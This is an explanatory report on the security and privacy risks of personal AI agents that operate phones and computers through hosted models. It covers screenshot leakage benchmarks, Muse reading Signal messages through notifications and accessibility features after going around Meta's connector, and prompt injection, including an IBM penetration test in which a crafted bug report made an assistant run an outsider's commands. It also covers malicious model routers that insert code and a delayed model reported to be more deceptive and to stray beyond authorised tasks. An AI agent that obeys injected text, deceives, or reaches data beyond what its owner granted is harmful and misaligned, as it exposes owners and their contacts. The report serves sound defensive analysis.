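# Security and privacy risks of giving AI agents control of personal devices through hosted, closed models

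## What does it mean to give an AI agent authority over a phone or computer?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly processes information about a situation, chooses an action and has it carried out. A personal agent does this with its owner's phone, computer and accounts. It can search a mailbox, fill in a web form, move files, book an appointment or buy something, all of which require the owner's data and access rights. The model is usually hosted, meaning that it runs on a company's servers and people use it over the internet, where they can see only its inputs and outputs. The owner of such an agent therefore lets a program act in their name and lets a company's servers receive the data it uses.

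Personal agents became a mass product in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that proactively suggests ideas and helps people towards their goals. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer people use it regularly, and internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed that some weeks after launch, just over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week.

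OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, a set of always-on agents inside ChatGPT. Each one works from its own computer in the cloud and, with permission, directly on the owner's laptop (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots are switched on by default for business customers on the Enterprise plan, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

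OpenClaw is open-source software that people install on their own computers. It appeared in November 2025, and a foundation now runs it, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026). *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026) calls it the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Because people run their own copies, no company has a count of users. The usual proxy is GitHub stars, which are bookmarks, and OpenClaw has over 390,000, according to ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a blog post. Anyone can inspect OpenClaw's code, but users who connect it to a commercial model still send data to the company hosting that model.

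### The agent loop

Around the model sits the client, the software that collects data from the device and carries out the actions the model chooses. Client and model work in a loop:

1. The client gathers something that describes the situation: a screenshot, a file, a message or the output of a command.
2. The client sends this to the hosted model, together with the owner's instruction and, usually, a record of the earlier steps.
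3. The model returns a proposed action, such as a tap at a certain point on the screen, a command to run or an email to send.
4. The client carries out the action with the owner's rights, collects the result and starts again, until the model returns a message that the task is complete.

Because the agent acts with the owner's rights, a website normally treats its clicks in a signed-in browser as the owner's. The website checks that the account is allowed to make a payment, but an ordinary sign-in does not show whether the owner wanted that payment.

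An agent may repeat this loop many times to complete a single request. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that phone agents working through the screen took an average of 18.6 steps per task on a set of everyday tasks, while agents using text commands took 10.7. One request can therefore cause the client to send data to the model's provider a dozen or more times. If the client reads a message early in the task, it may send that message again with each later step.

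### Four routes of control

An agent's access depends on how its client gets data and carries out actions. The client can do this in four main ways, and products often combine them.

With screen control, an agent uses the device much as a person would. The client captures the display, the model picks a spot, and the client simulates a tap or types text. According to *ActReal* (2026), agents on Android phones commonly do this through a debugging channel or through the Accessibility Service, a system feature that lets software read and operate other apps on behalf of people with disabilities. Android normally uses sandboxing and permissions to keep each app's data separate from other apps. Screen control gets around that separation because every app draws on the same display. The agent can't reach data that never appears on the screen, but it can see everything that does, including a message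 preview that pops up during an unrelated task. It can also do anything the owner could do by touch in any app where the owner is signed in.

The command line removes that last limit. Android has a text interface for developers, the Android Debug Bridge, through which a program can query and change the phone without displaying anything. Gu and colleagues compared this route with screen control on identical tasks. To delete one video, the screen agent took seven steps, which included opening the file manager, going through its menus, searching and confirming. The command-line agent listed the folder, deleted the file and listed the folder again. On AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks, the best command-line agent succeeded 71.8% of the time, against 69.3% for the best screen agent that the researchers could rerun. On 45 further tasks, which the team designed around the weak points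 of touchscreens, the success rates were 68.9% for the command line and 33.3% for screen control. One of these tasks is to find out whether anyone texted the owner during yesterday's meetings. The agent has to combine the owner's calendar and messages to answer, and this ability makes the command line useful but also exposes a lot of the owner's information.

An ordinary app has to ask before it reads contacts or messages. Gu and colleagues warn that a command-line agent on a real phone reads private storage without those permission prompts, which makes it "a privileged on-device process that sees the user's data in clear form". The models in their study were hosted, so whatever the agent read went to the model's provider at every step.

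Android's permission system still blocks some of what an agent tries to do. About 6% of the command-line failures that the team classified came from agents stuck on blocked clipboard or text-message calls. The tests also used emulated phones, where agents could reach more than they would on an ordinary retail phone. On a retail phone, the owner must first switch on debugging, and the system keeps the debugging shell out of other apps' private folders. Personal computers offer less of this protection. A program that the owner starts on a laptop can generally open most of the owner's files, and OpenClaw runs there with the ability to run scripts, change local files and operate the browser.

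A connector is a link that lets an agent use an account or app, such as email, without going through the screen. Dots can reach more than 4,000 apps this way, Riley reports. According to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, Muse users commonly connect email and calendars, and the agent makes purchases through a connector from Plaid, a company that links payment apps to bank accounts. Connectors are the easiest route to restrict, since each one covers a named service and can come with a permission scope, meaning the set of data an agent may read and actions it may take. Within that service, though, a connector with full scope can give an agent more data than the screen does, such as fifteen years of searchable email rather than only the emails it opens.

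The cloud computer moves the client off the owner's device. The agent gets a machine in the company's data centre and uses a browser there to sign in to websites as the owner. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can do this with the help of a password manager. This setup protects the owner's laptop, because a mistake on the cloud machine cannot erase files that are only on the laptop. Meta also tells users that it isolates each agent in its own virtual machine, which should keep customers' data separate. Neither protection limits what the agent can do inside the accounts where it is signed in, and the signed-in sessions are now on hardware that the owner does not control.

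Because products combine these routes, closing one may leave the same data open through another. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, November 2026) describes tests that Reuters ran with staff of the encrypted messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit. When the testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it bypassed Meta's connector tool. It took the text from push notifications on an Android phone, and used the accessibility and screenshot functions on an Apple laptop. Meta replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Even if that is true, an owner may be surprised, because someone who allows notifications during set-up may not have thought about encrypted messages.

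### An example: the plumber's deposit

Suppose an owner tells an agent, "Find the email from the plumber, agree a time for next week and pay the deposit." The plumber has sent one email, with a quote and a request for an $80 deposit. The agent is connected to the owner's email, calendar and payment account, with full permissions for each.

| Part of the task | What the agent must read | What it could read | What it could do |
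|---|---|---|---|
| Find the email | The plumber's message and its attachment | The whole mailbox, including medical letters, bank notices and password-reset links | Send, forward or delete any email; use reset links to get into other accounts |
| Agree a time | The owner's free hours next week | Every appointment, with names, places and notes | Commit the owner to a visit; move or cancel other appointments |
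| Pay the deposit | The amount and the plumber's payment details | Balances, past payments and saved cards | Pay the wrong sum or the wrong person, or pay twice |

The instruction leaves out the plumber's name, the amount, the hours that suit the owner, the account to use, and what to do if the plumber now wants $120. A human assistant would use judgement to fill some of these gaps and ask about the rest. The agent has to do the same, and it has far more access than the errand needs.

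### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, set out a rule against this kind of excess, called the principle of least privilege. Every program and user should operate with the smallest set of rights the job requires, to limit the damage from an accident or an attack. For the plumber, those would be the rights to read one email thread, see free and busy hours, reply to one address, add one calendar entry and make one payment of up to $80.

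Nobody has that list at the start of the task, though it is easy to write afterwards. The plumber may have written from a personal address, or the quote may be in a second email from a colleague, and the agent finds out only by looking. A conventional program does the same job every day, so its developer can fix its rights in advance, but an agent's job changes with each request, which pushes both companies and owners towards broad, standing access. Partial versions of the principle exist. For example, when a Dot has no task and goes looking for ways to help, OpenAI makes its app connections read-only, which limits what the agent can change but not what it can read.

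Even an agent with exactly the right permissions can use them for the wrong person. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes this problem. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing rights it legitimately holds. Hardy's example is a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had the right to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had no right to touch those records gave the compiler their file name as the place to put its debugging output, and the compiler overwrote them. Every access check passed because the compiler, which acted for both the system and the user, used a right it held from the system to carry out the user's instructions.

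An agent with access to a mailbox is in a similar position, since it holds the owner's rights and reads text from anyone who has the owner's address. An email that looks like it came from the plumber could contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. This technique is called prompt injection. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM (2026) found the same pattern in a commercial assistant that reads bug reports and proposes software repairs. An outsider with no right to change a project's code could write a bug report that caused the outsider's commands to run on the assistant's own servers once a developer passed the report to the assistant. The researchers conclude that many weaknesses in agents repeat those of earlier computing systems.

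### Three kinds of harm

Disclosure means that information reaches someone the owner did not intend to share it with. The agent might tell the plumber about a medical appointment when explaining why the owner is unavailable on Tuesday. Data routinely sent to the model's provider is a borderline case, because the owner has agreed to this in general but has seldom thought about the particular email being sent. Once another party has a copy, the owner cannot undo the disclosure from the device.

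An unauthorised action is a payment, message, booking or other step that the owner did not approve. An attacker may have caused it, or the agent may have exceeded its instructions. The owner will often find out, for example when a payment appears on a statement or a plumber booked by mistake arrives, but by then they may already have to bear the cost. Paul reports that Meta's terms of service make Muse users responsible for what the agent does.

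Damaged data is data that has lost its integrity, meaning that stored records have become incomplete or incorrect without the owner intending it. An agent can cause this without an attacker and without taking any forbidden step. Among the failed command-line runs that Gu and colleagues classified, about 4% involved errors with time, such as confusing morning with evening or using the wrong time zone, and just under 1% involved a sweeping deletion that also wiped neighbouring data. Among failed screen runs, 4.5% deleted or moved the wrong item, or only the first of several. These are shares of failures in a benchmark, so they don't give a rate for ordinary use, but they show how small the errors can be. If the agent books a plumber for eight in the morning but enters eight in the evening, the calendar looks normal, and the owner may not notice the mistake until the plumber arrives.

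## What personal data does an agent collect and send away in ordinary use?

An agent asked to find a plumber's email has to look through the inbox. If it works through screenshots, the client captures the inbox and sends the image to the hosted model. The image shows the plumber's message along with the senders and subject lines of nearby messages, perhaps from a bank, a child's school and a clinic confirming an appointment. This happens even when there is no attacker and the agent is working as its developers intended.

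### Why a screenshot contains more than the task needs

A screenshot records everything on the display, whether or not the task requires it. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong et al., 2026) lists 30 ways that private information appears on phone screens. Five are outside any app: app icons, gallery thumbnails, push notifications, widgets and the status bar. The other 25 are inside apps, and some are easy to overlook, such as the label on an alarm, the time zone in a settings menu or the contents of a shopping cart.

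A simple client sends the whole screenshot instead of cropping it first, because it relies on the model to work out which part of the screen matters. Screenshots suit developers because they work with almost any app. All ten phone-agent systems that Cen and colleagues list use them. Four of the ten also take a structured text description of the screen, which can contain the same names, amounts and messages.

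In tests by Cen and colleagues, an agent captured an average of 11.4 screenshots per task while doing things like adding a contact or ordering a restaurant's top dish. Of the private information on the screens, the team counted 24.8% as unnecessary for the task and 19.7% as necessary, which leaves more than half unassigned. The researchers also removed failed taps, wrong turns and unexpected pop-ups from their recordings. An agent in ordinary use runs into these, and each one can expose another screen.

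### How a model infers what no screen states

Some private information, such as a name or a phone number, appears on the screen in plain words, but some can only be inferred by combining several screens. For example, while an agent is ordering dinner, the home screen might have an icon for a glucose-monitoring app, a pharmacy notification might show that a repeat prescription is ready, and the order history might be full of low-sugar meals. Anyone who saw all three would suspect diabetes, even though the word appears nowhere. They could also infer income from the neighbourhood in a delivery address, the price of a usual order or the class of seat in an airline's notification. A stranger looking over the owner's shoulder could draw the same conclusions, but a model can do it for every user at little cost.

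PriMobiBench, published in September 2026, measures how much a model can recover in this way. The study assumes that the model's provider, or someone else with access to the agent's data, has the screenshots and only reads them. Leakage means that this reader can recover true facts about the owner. The facts come from a list of 25 attributes, which the team drew from European data-protection law, AI companies' privacy policies and existing collections of phone screens. The attributes fall into five groups: identifiers, social attributes such as occupation and sexual orientation, behaviour and preferences, health, and finances.

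The researchers invented 50 phone users, each with a value for all 25 attributes. An automated agent then carried out set tasks in 16 Android apps: Settings, Calendar, Clock, Contacts, Chrome, BBC News, Reddit, Amazon, Uber Eats, Booking.com, YouTube, TikTok, Spotify, X, Facebook and Instagram. The researchers planted about 7 to 10 of a user's details in each run. They entered most of these in the phone or app beforehand and added the remaining 32% by having an image model redraw part of the screenshot. The 320 runs contained 2,960 planted details in total.

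Four open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then had to read the screenshots in order and list the private information on each one. The recognition rate is the share of planted details they found. The models then had to fill in the user's profile from what they had collected, and the profile rate is the share of attributes they got right.

| Model | Details recognised | Whole profile | Explicit attributes in profile | Inferred attributes in profile |
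|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 43.8% | 40.1% | 58.9% | 25.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 65.2% | 47.6% | 62.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 75.4% | 56.2% | 81.7% | 37.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 70.7% | 60.3% | 76.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.5% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 59.1% |

Recognition was lower in another analysis in the same paper, at 74.7% for GPT-5-mini and 59.5% for the larger Qwen model. The strongest model still found most of the personal data in both analyses. GPT-5-mini got names, genders, phone numbers and email addresses right 87% to 93% of the time, and payment cards and income levels 82% to 88% of the time. Accuracy was 73% to 90% for health attributes with clear visual cues and 20% to 54% for subtler ones. Behaviour and preferences were hardest, with most models scoring below 50%.

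Some of these scores are less impressive than they look, because the study uses only four income levels and two gender values. A blind guess at income would be right about a quarter of the time. A language model completed the invented profiles so that traits fitted together, such as income and occupation, which may make one trait easier to predict from another than it is with real people. Planting private information in the screenshots does not seem to have inflated the results. On unaltered screenshots that already contained private information, GPT-5-mini recognised 81.2% of the details and got 72.4% of profile attributes right. On iPhone screenshots the figures were 78.6% and 65.2%. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and the models behind personal agents in late 2026 are considerably stronger.

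The numbers measure what someone holding the screenshots could learn by trying. They are not evidence that any provider compiles such profiles. Building a profile also takes deliberate effort. GPT-5-mini got only 41.7% of the attributes right when it described the user freely, compared with 71.2% when it was made to revise the profile over several rounds. How long a provider keeps the screenshots therefore matters, since someone could use them to build a profile later.

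A model can also keep the profile current. The researchers followed their 50 users through four tasks each and changed about three of each user's habits or preferences between tasks. GPT-5-mini, which saw each task separately, identified the new value in 68% of 451 changes. In a related experiment, asking the smaller Qwen model for the profile five times raised its score from 33.7% to 52.3%. The screenshots were the same each time, so the gain came from the model building on its earlier answers, not from seeing more of the user's data.

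Owners may find it hard to judge this risk by looking at their own screens. Cen and colleagues showed runs to 16 people and asked how exposed each kind of information was. The models had correctly inferred the attribute in 32% of the cases participants rated low-risk or uncertain. As a remedy, the team blurred private elements the task did not need before sending the screenshot off the device. This cut successful profiling by 31% to 47% and reduced the agents' correct actions by 6% to 10%.

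### Whether agents notice that a screen is private

An agent might do less harm if it recognised sensitive content and checked with the owner before using it. *Mind the Third Eye! Benchmarking Privacy Awareness in MLLM-powered Smartphone Agents* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents do this with SAPA-Bench, a benchmark of 7,138 scenarios from 50 apps. Each scenario pairs a screenshot with an instruction that involves private data, such as entering a password to log in. The right response is to warn the owner of the risk and ask for confirmation. GPT-4o drafted the instructions and reference answers, and human annotators checked them.

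With no hint that privacy mattered, the seven models gave a suitable warning in only 12% to 22% of cases. An explicit hint raised this to 67% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model, and 55% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o often recognized that a screen was sensitive but did not stop to warn the owner. It flagged 80% of the scenarios as private, but without a hint it gave a warning in only about 16% of them. These models are old, and current ones may well do better.

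Every scenario in SAPA-Bench involves private data, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. The open model LLaVA-NeXT reached 80%, but probably by flagging nearly everything, since it flagged mildly and highly sensitive screens at almost the same rate and named the right category of information in under 3% of cases. Gemini's rate rose from 56% on the least sensitive screens to 91% on the most sensitive, which is better evidence that it was recognising sensitive data.

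Even a hosted model that recognized sensitive data perfectly would have to receive a screenshot before it could judge it. A warning from the model may stop the agent from typing a card number into a form, but only software on the device could keep the screenshot from reaching the provider.

### How Muse obtained Signal messages

The benchmarks use invented people, but a case from November 2026 involved a real message. A Meta employee was using Muse on her own phone when it reminded her to reply to her sister. The sister had written on Signal, which the employee had not knowingly given Muse access to. A colleague then reported that Muse had default permission to read push notifications on Android phones. Paul, who reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about Muse, ran the tests with Signal and the AI Now Institute to see whether others could reproduce this.

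Muse got the text through notifications on an Android phone and through accessibility functions and screenshots on a Mac, using permissions from its initial set-up. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same requests failed on an iPhone. The difference is partly due to how Apple builds the two systems. *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (Reuters, 2026) notes that Apple sandboxes apps on iPhones and iPads, whereas a Mac app can access the full disk if the user allows it. The iPhone result applies only to the versions the testers used.

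Signal uses end-to-end encryption, which means that the sender's device encrypts each message and only the recipient's device can decrypt it. Signal's own servers and anyone tapping the network cannot read it. The encryption worked as intended in this case. The sister's phone encrypted her message, the employee's phone decrypted it, and Android displayed the text in a notification, where Muse read it. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) notes that a private chat still has to appear as readable text for its recipient.

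Encryption protects a message as it travels between two devices, but an agent works on one of those devices with the owner's permissions, so it can read the message once it is decrypted. If the agent's model is hosted, the client then sends the text to the company running the model. That connection is normally encrypted too, but the company can read the text it receives.

Meta's spokesperson pointed to the permissions that users grant and told Paul that the examples were isolated incidents. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports a fuller reply, in which Meta said that Android users must opt in to notification access, which is not specific to Muse, and that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm this on a settings page. Meta added that its employees use different versions of Muse from the public, which might explain why one employee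 found the notification permission already on. It would not explain the results of the tests with Signal and AI Now, whose staff presumably used the public version.

Signal competes with Meta's WhatsApp, so it is not a neutral party. But in its replies, Meta explains how Muse got access and does not deny that it did. The disagreement is mostly about what the owner agreed to. Permission to read notifications covers a function of the device, so the data it exposes depends on which apps send notifications and what they put in them. Meta could therefore be right that the employee, or anyone else, granted the permission even if, as the owner says, nobody asked about Signal.

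Two days after Paul's report, Signal announced a defence aimed mainly at the assistants that Apple and Google build into their operating systems. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, explains that Signal now blocks screenshots on iOS 27, and blocks capture on Android when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. The Mac app lacks this protection because Signal found no way to add it without badly damaging the app. Mac users have to exclude Signal in Siri's settings themselves, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026).

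Whittaker concedes that blocking screenshots is an incomplete remedy, because an agent may be able to get the same content from files on the device. It also would not stop an agent from reading notifications, as Muse did on Android. An owner can set Signal to leave message text out of its notifications, but must then open the app to read a message. Whittaker wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a simple way to opt an app out of all AI access, including access to notifications and files. Until they do, developers have to find and block each means of access separately.

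### The people who never agreed

The employee could at least change her settings, but her sister had no such choice. Lin and colleagues trace the usual approach to privacy, notifying people and letting them choose, to principles that the US government published in 1973. On a phone, the person holding it gets the notice and the choice, while everyone who writes to that person gets neither.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test in a 2004 article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, and developed it in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. In her theory, each social setting has norms about which flows of information from one party to another are appropriate, so information does not divide neatly into public and private. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness, but telling the patient's employer the same thing breaks the norms of medicine, and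 for Nissenbaum that breach makes it a violation of privacy.

The theory describes a flow of information by five things: who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes. Nissenbaum calls the last of these the transmission principle; examples are confidentiality, legal compulsion and sale. Changing any one of the five can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. Several of them change when an agent with a hosted model reads the sister's message.

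| | The sister writes to the owner | The agent reads the message |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The sister | Software on the owner's phone |
| Recipient | The owner | The company that hosts the model |
| Subject | The sister and anyone she mentions | The same people |
| Kind of information | Family news | Family news and whatever a model can infer from it |
| Terms | Confidence between sisters | Terms of service that the owner accepted and the sister never saw |

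People have always shared messages they receive, for example by showing a sister's text to a husband or having an assistant open the post. This is compatible with contextual integrity, because the norms of families and offices allow some sharing, and a correspondent usually has a rough idea of who else might read a message. But the sister has no reason to expect that a technology company will receive her text, and she chose an app whose purpose is to prevent that.

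Email is a harder case because another company often holds the data already. A message to a Gmail address is on Google's servers before an agent reads it, and the agent adds one more company to the flow. Some would say that the model's provider is infrastructure, like a mail host or a spam filter, and not a recipient in Nissenbaum's sense. That argument is strongest if the provider discards the text after the one task, and much weaker if the agent remembers what it read. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, describes this danger with Muse, whose memory could come to hold information about friends, relatives and contacts who don't use it.

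Under Nissenbaum's theory, a new flow of information that breaks existing norms is suspect at first, but it can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old arrangement did. The case is strong for an agent that reads messages aloud to a blind person, because it makes the conversation possible, and weaker for one that gives its owner an unrequested reminder to answer a sister. The theory has no formula for the cases in between, and norms about agents are still forming. It is useful in practice because an assessment based on it includes the sister's expectations, while a permission screen reflects only the owner's.

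An agent user's friends and relatives can do little to protect themselves. Signal's block protects a conversation only on devices that have it, and Whittaker notes that someone who switches it off may expose their contacts' messages along with their own. The risk grows with the size of the group. If one person in ten used an agent that reads messages, and these users were spread evenly, a member of a ten-person group chat would face a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) that at least one of the other nine used one. The member would have no way of knowing which ones did.

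## What can a user not check when the model is closed and hosted by someone else?

Someone whose agent uses a hosted model has to rely on what the company discloses about how long it keeps the data, which model it runs and who else handles the traffic. Researchers can test some of this from outside, but their tests work best on models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are public. The weights of the models behind products such as Dots are secret.

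### Retention, training and human review

OpenAI's general consumer terms do not mention Dots, but they presumably apply because Dots are part of ChatGPT. How OpenAI handles data depends on how the data reaches it. The table combines OpenAI's published user terms with the account of its zero-retention option in Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*. The API (application programming interface) in the last row lets software reach a model directly, without the ChatGPT app.

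| How the data reaches OpenAI | How long OpenAI keeps it | Whether OpenAI trains on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat in a personal account | Up to 30 days after the user deletes it, with exceptions | Yes, depending on the user's settings |
| Temporary chat in a personal account | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes | No |
| Business, Enterprise or Edu workspace | Separate business terms | Not by default |
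| API | Eligible customers can arrange for no retention, with an exception | Not by default |

OpenAI may therefore train on an email from the plumber if it arrives through a personal ChatGPT account whose owner hasn't opted out, but by default it doesn't if OpenClaw sends the email through the API. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reports that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, so people who use other companies' agents have reason to look for an opt-out too. Companies also change their terms after people sign up. In August 2025 Anthropic, which had not previously trained on consumers' chats by default, told Claude users that it would start doing so unless they opted out.

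OpenAI can keep data past the 30-day limit if it has already separated the data from the user's account and identity, or if it must hold the data for security or legal reasons. Deleting a chat also does not remove anything a model has already learned from it. The user can see that the chat has disappeared from their own history, which happens immediately, but cannot check whether copies remain on the servers.

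The provider's staff may also read the data. OpenAI allows a limited number of employees and outside contractors to see content when they need to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It logs this access but keeps the logs itself. Contractors do use this access, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*. OpenAI advises users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want someone to review. An agent's owner can hardly follow this advice, because the client sends whatever is on the screen or in the mailbox, not just what the user types.

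### How a court overrode a deletion promise

A court may prevent a company from deleting data that it intended to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete, because the logs might contain evidence. The order covered ordinary consumer accounts and API traffic. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. Its duty to preserve new chats ended that September. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* warns users that legal developments may affect how long it keeps data.

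The people whose chats OpenAI preserved were not parties to the lawsuit and had no practical way to opt out. The preservation order did not affect API customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their data. A promise not to store data therefore protects an agent's owner better than a promise to delete it later, but the owner has to trust the company to keep either promise.

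### How to test which model answers

Dots ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at launch, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). An owner can't confirm this by asking the agent. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues gave three open models a hidden instruction to call themselves Llama, Meta's model, and the models mostly complied. A host can save money by substituting a smaller model or by quantising the advertised one, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Meta does this with its agents. Published tests mostly cover companies that host or resell other developers' models.

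The basic test compares two sets of answers, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the service under suspicion. Language models pick their words partly at random, so even the same model seldom gives the same long answer twice, and a tester has to compare the patterns across many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It rests on how similar two answers are on average when both come from the reference (R), when both come from the service (S), and when one comes from each:

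distance = similarity(R, R) + similarity(S, S) − 2 × similarity(R, S)

Suppose the model must answer "ask" or "pay" when a payment comes up. The reference model answers "ask" 90% of the time, and the service answers "ask" 60% of the time. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two from the service match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. One answer from each matches with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18, and it would be zero for identical models. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers had the same word fragment or character.

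Two small sets of answers will be some distance apart by chance, even if they come from the same model. The tester can allow for this by mixing all the answers, dividing them at random into two groups and measuring the distance again, many times. If fewer than 5% of these random divisions give a distance at least as large as the original one, the tester concludes that the models differ.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on quantised and watermarked versions of five open models, which they had altered themselves. They gave each model 25 fragments of Wikipedia text to continue and collected about ten answers per fragment. The test's median power, meaning the share of real differences it detects, was 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta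 had published. Perplexity's version of the smallest model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A positive result does not prove fraud or even lower quality. A host may have made a mistake in its settings, and the distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy on coding problems. The paper discloses that one of its authors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, a host that passed every test.

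Using the same kind of test, Cai and colleagues found that a host could avoid detection by using a quantised model for only some of the answers. When 20% of answers came from the quantised model, the test flagged the host about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest host. For smaller models, it caught less than a fifth of cases even when every answer came from the quantised version. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

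The strongest software method that Cai and colleagues studied compares the probabilities that a model assigns to each word. Providers can refuse to reveal these probabilities, and the method can't be used on closed models because the tester needs a copy of the model for comparison. The researchers have more hope for confidential computing, in which the hardware can certify what it runs, but this depends on providers adopting it.

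The only reference for testing a closed model is the developer's official service. A tester can compare a reseller's service against it, or check whether the official service has changed since last month. Neither comparison shows whether the developer is running the model it advertises, because the reference also comes from the developer.

A provider can also change how a model behaves without replacing it, such as by making it reason for less time before it acts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether an audit could tell such changes from a swap. The audit flagged 78% of swaps to a different base model, 61% of switches between minimum and high reasoning effort in the same model, and only 8% of small adjustments to the randomness of the answers. A tester therefore can't tell from an alarm alone whether the model was swapped or its reasoning effort changed, and an agent's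 owner may care about both.

### What a silent update does to earlier testing

Suppose an owner gives an agent 100 practice tasks that involve a payment, and the agent asks for approval every time. Some doubt remains, because an agent that fails to ask 3% of the time would still pass all 100 tasks about once in 21 attempts. If the provider then updates the model, the owner no longer has a direct test of the agent that will make the payments. The new model may be more or less careful, even if the app looks the same.

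An update can also affect tasks it was not meant to change. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on a small set of coding examples, then asked it to continue Wikipedia text. Their test detected a difference from the original model's output more than half the time, even after a single pass through the examples. This shows that the wording changed, but not that the model became worse at the task. Still, an update aimed at coding might also change how an agent handles email.

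Small changes in a model's output format can break a program that uses the output. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The June version often put formatting marks around the code it wrote. A program that ran the answer directly would fail because of these marks, even though a person would ignore them.

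New versions can also be worse in ways that matter more to an agent's owner. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns less than a day before it launched Dots, which ran on the model Astra was meant to succeed. The Wall Street Journal reported that the delayed model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's tests caught this before release. An owner has no comparable tests and, if the model had been released, would have learned of the problem only from the agent's behaviour.

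Gao and colleagues propose saving a service's answers and comparing later answers with them, which would reveal a change without access to the weights. This is practical for a developer who sends the same prompts through an API every week, but harder for the owner of a personal agent, whose answers also depend on its memory and that day's mailbox. The owner could still repeat a few harmless tasks after a known update, such as having the agent draft a payment and checking that it stops for approval. A few repetitions would show whether the agent had stopped requesting approval altogether, but would probably miss a new failure that occurs once in fifty payments.

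### Companies between the owner and the model

Some clients reach the model through a router, a service that passes requests to one or more model providers. People use routers to get lower prices, to pay more conveniently or to use models that are unavailable in their country. Someone who uses Dots in OpenAI's own app does not need a router, so the risk is mainly to people who assemble their own agents, for example by connecting OpenClaw to a cheap reseller.

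*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a router passes a client's request to a model provider. The router checks the customer's account, chooses one of its own accounts with a provider and forwards the request under that account's key. The answer comes back the same way. Encryption protects each of the two connections, but the router decrypts the request in between, so it can read or change everything that passes through.

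This is especially dangerous for an agent because the answer may contain a tool call, an action for the client to carry out. If the model returns an instruction to pay $80 to the plumber, the router can replace the plumber's account number with another. The client then makes the payment with the owner's rights, while the model provider's record shows the original, correct answer.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested routers for malicious behavior. They bought access to 28 paid routers from online shops, including the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the answers. Two routers attacked only under certain conditions to avoid detection. The researchers also planted login keys for Amazon's cloud service as bait, and 17 routers touched them. One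 router took cryptocurrency from a wallet after the researchers let the wallet's private key pass through it.

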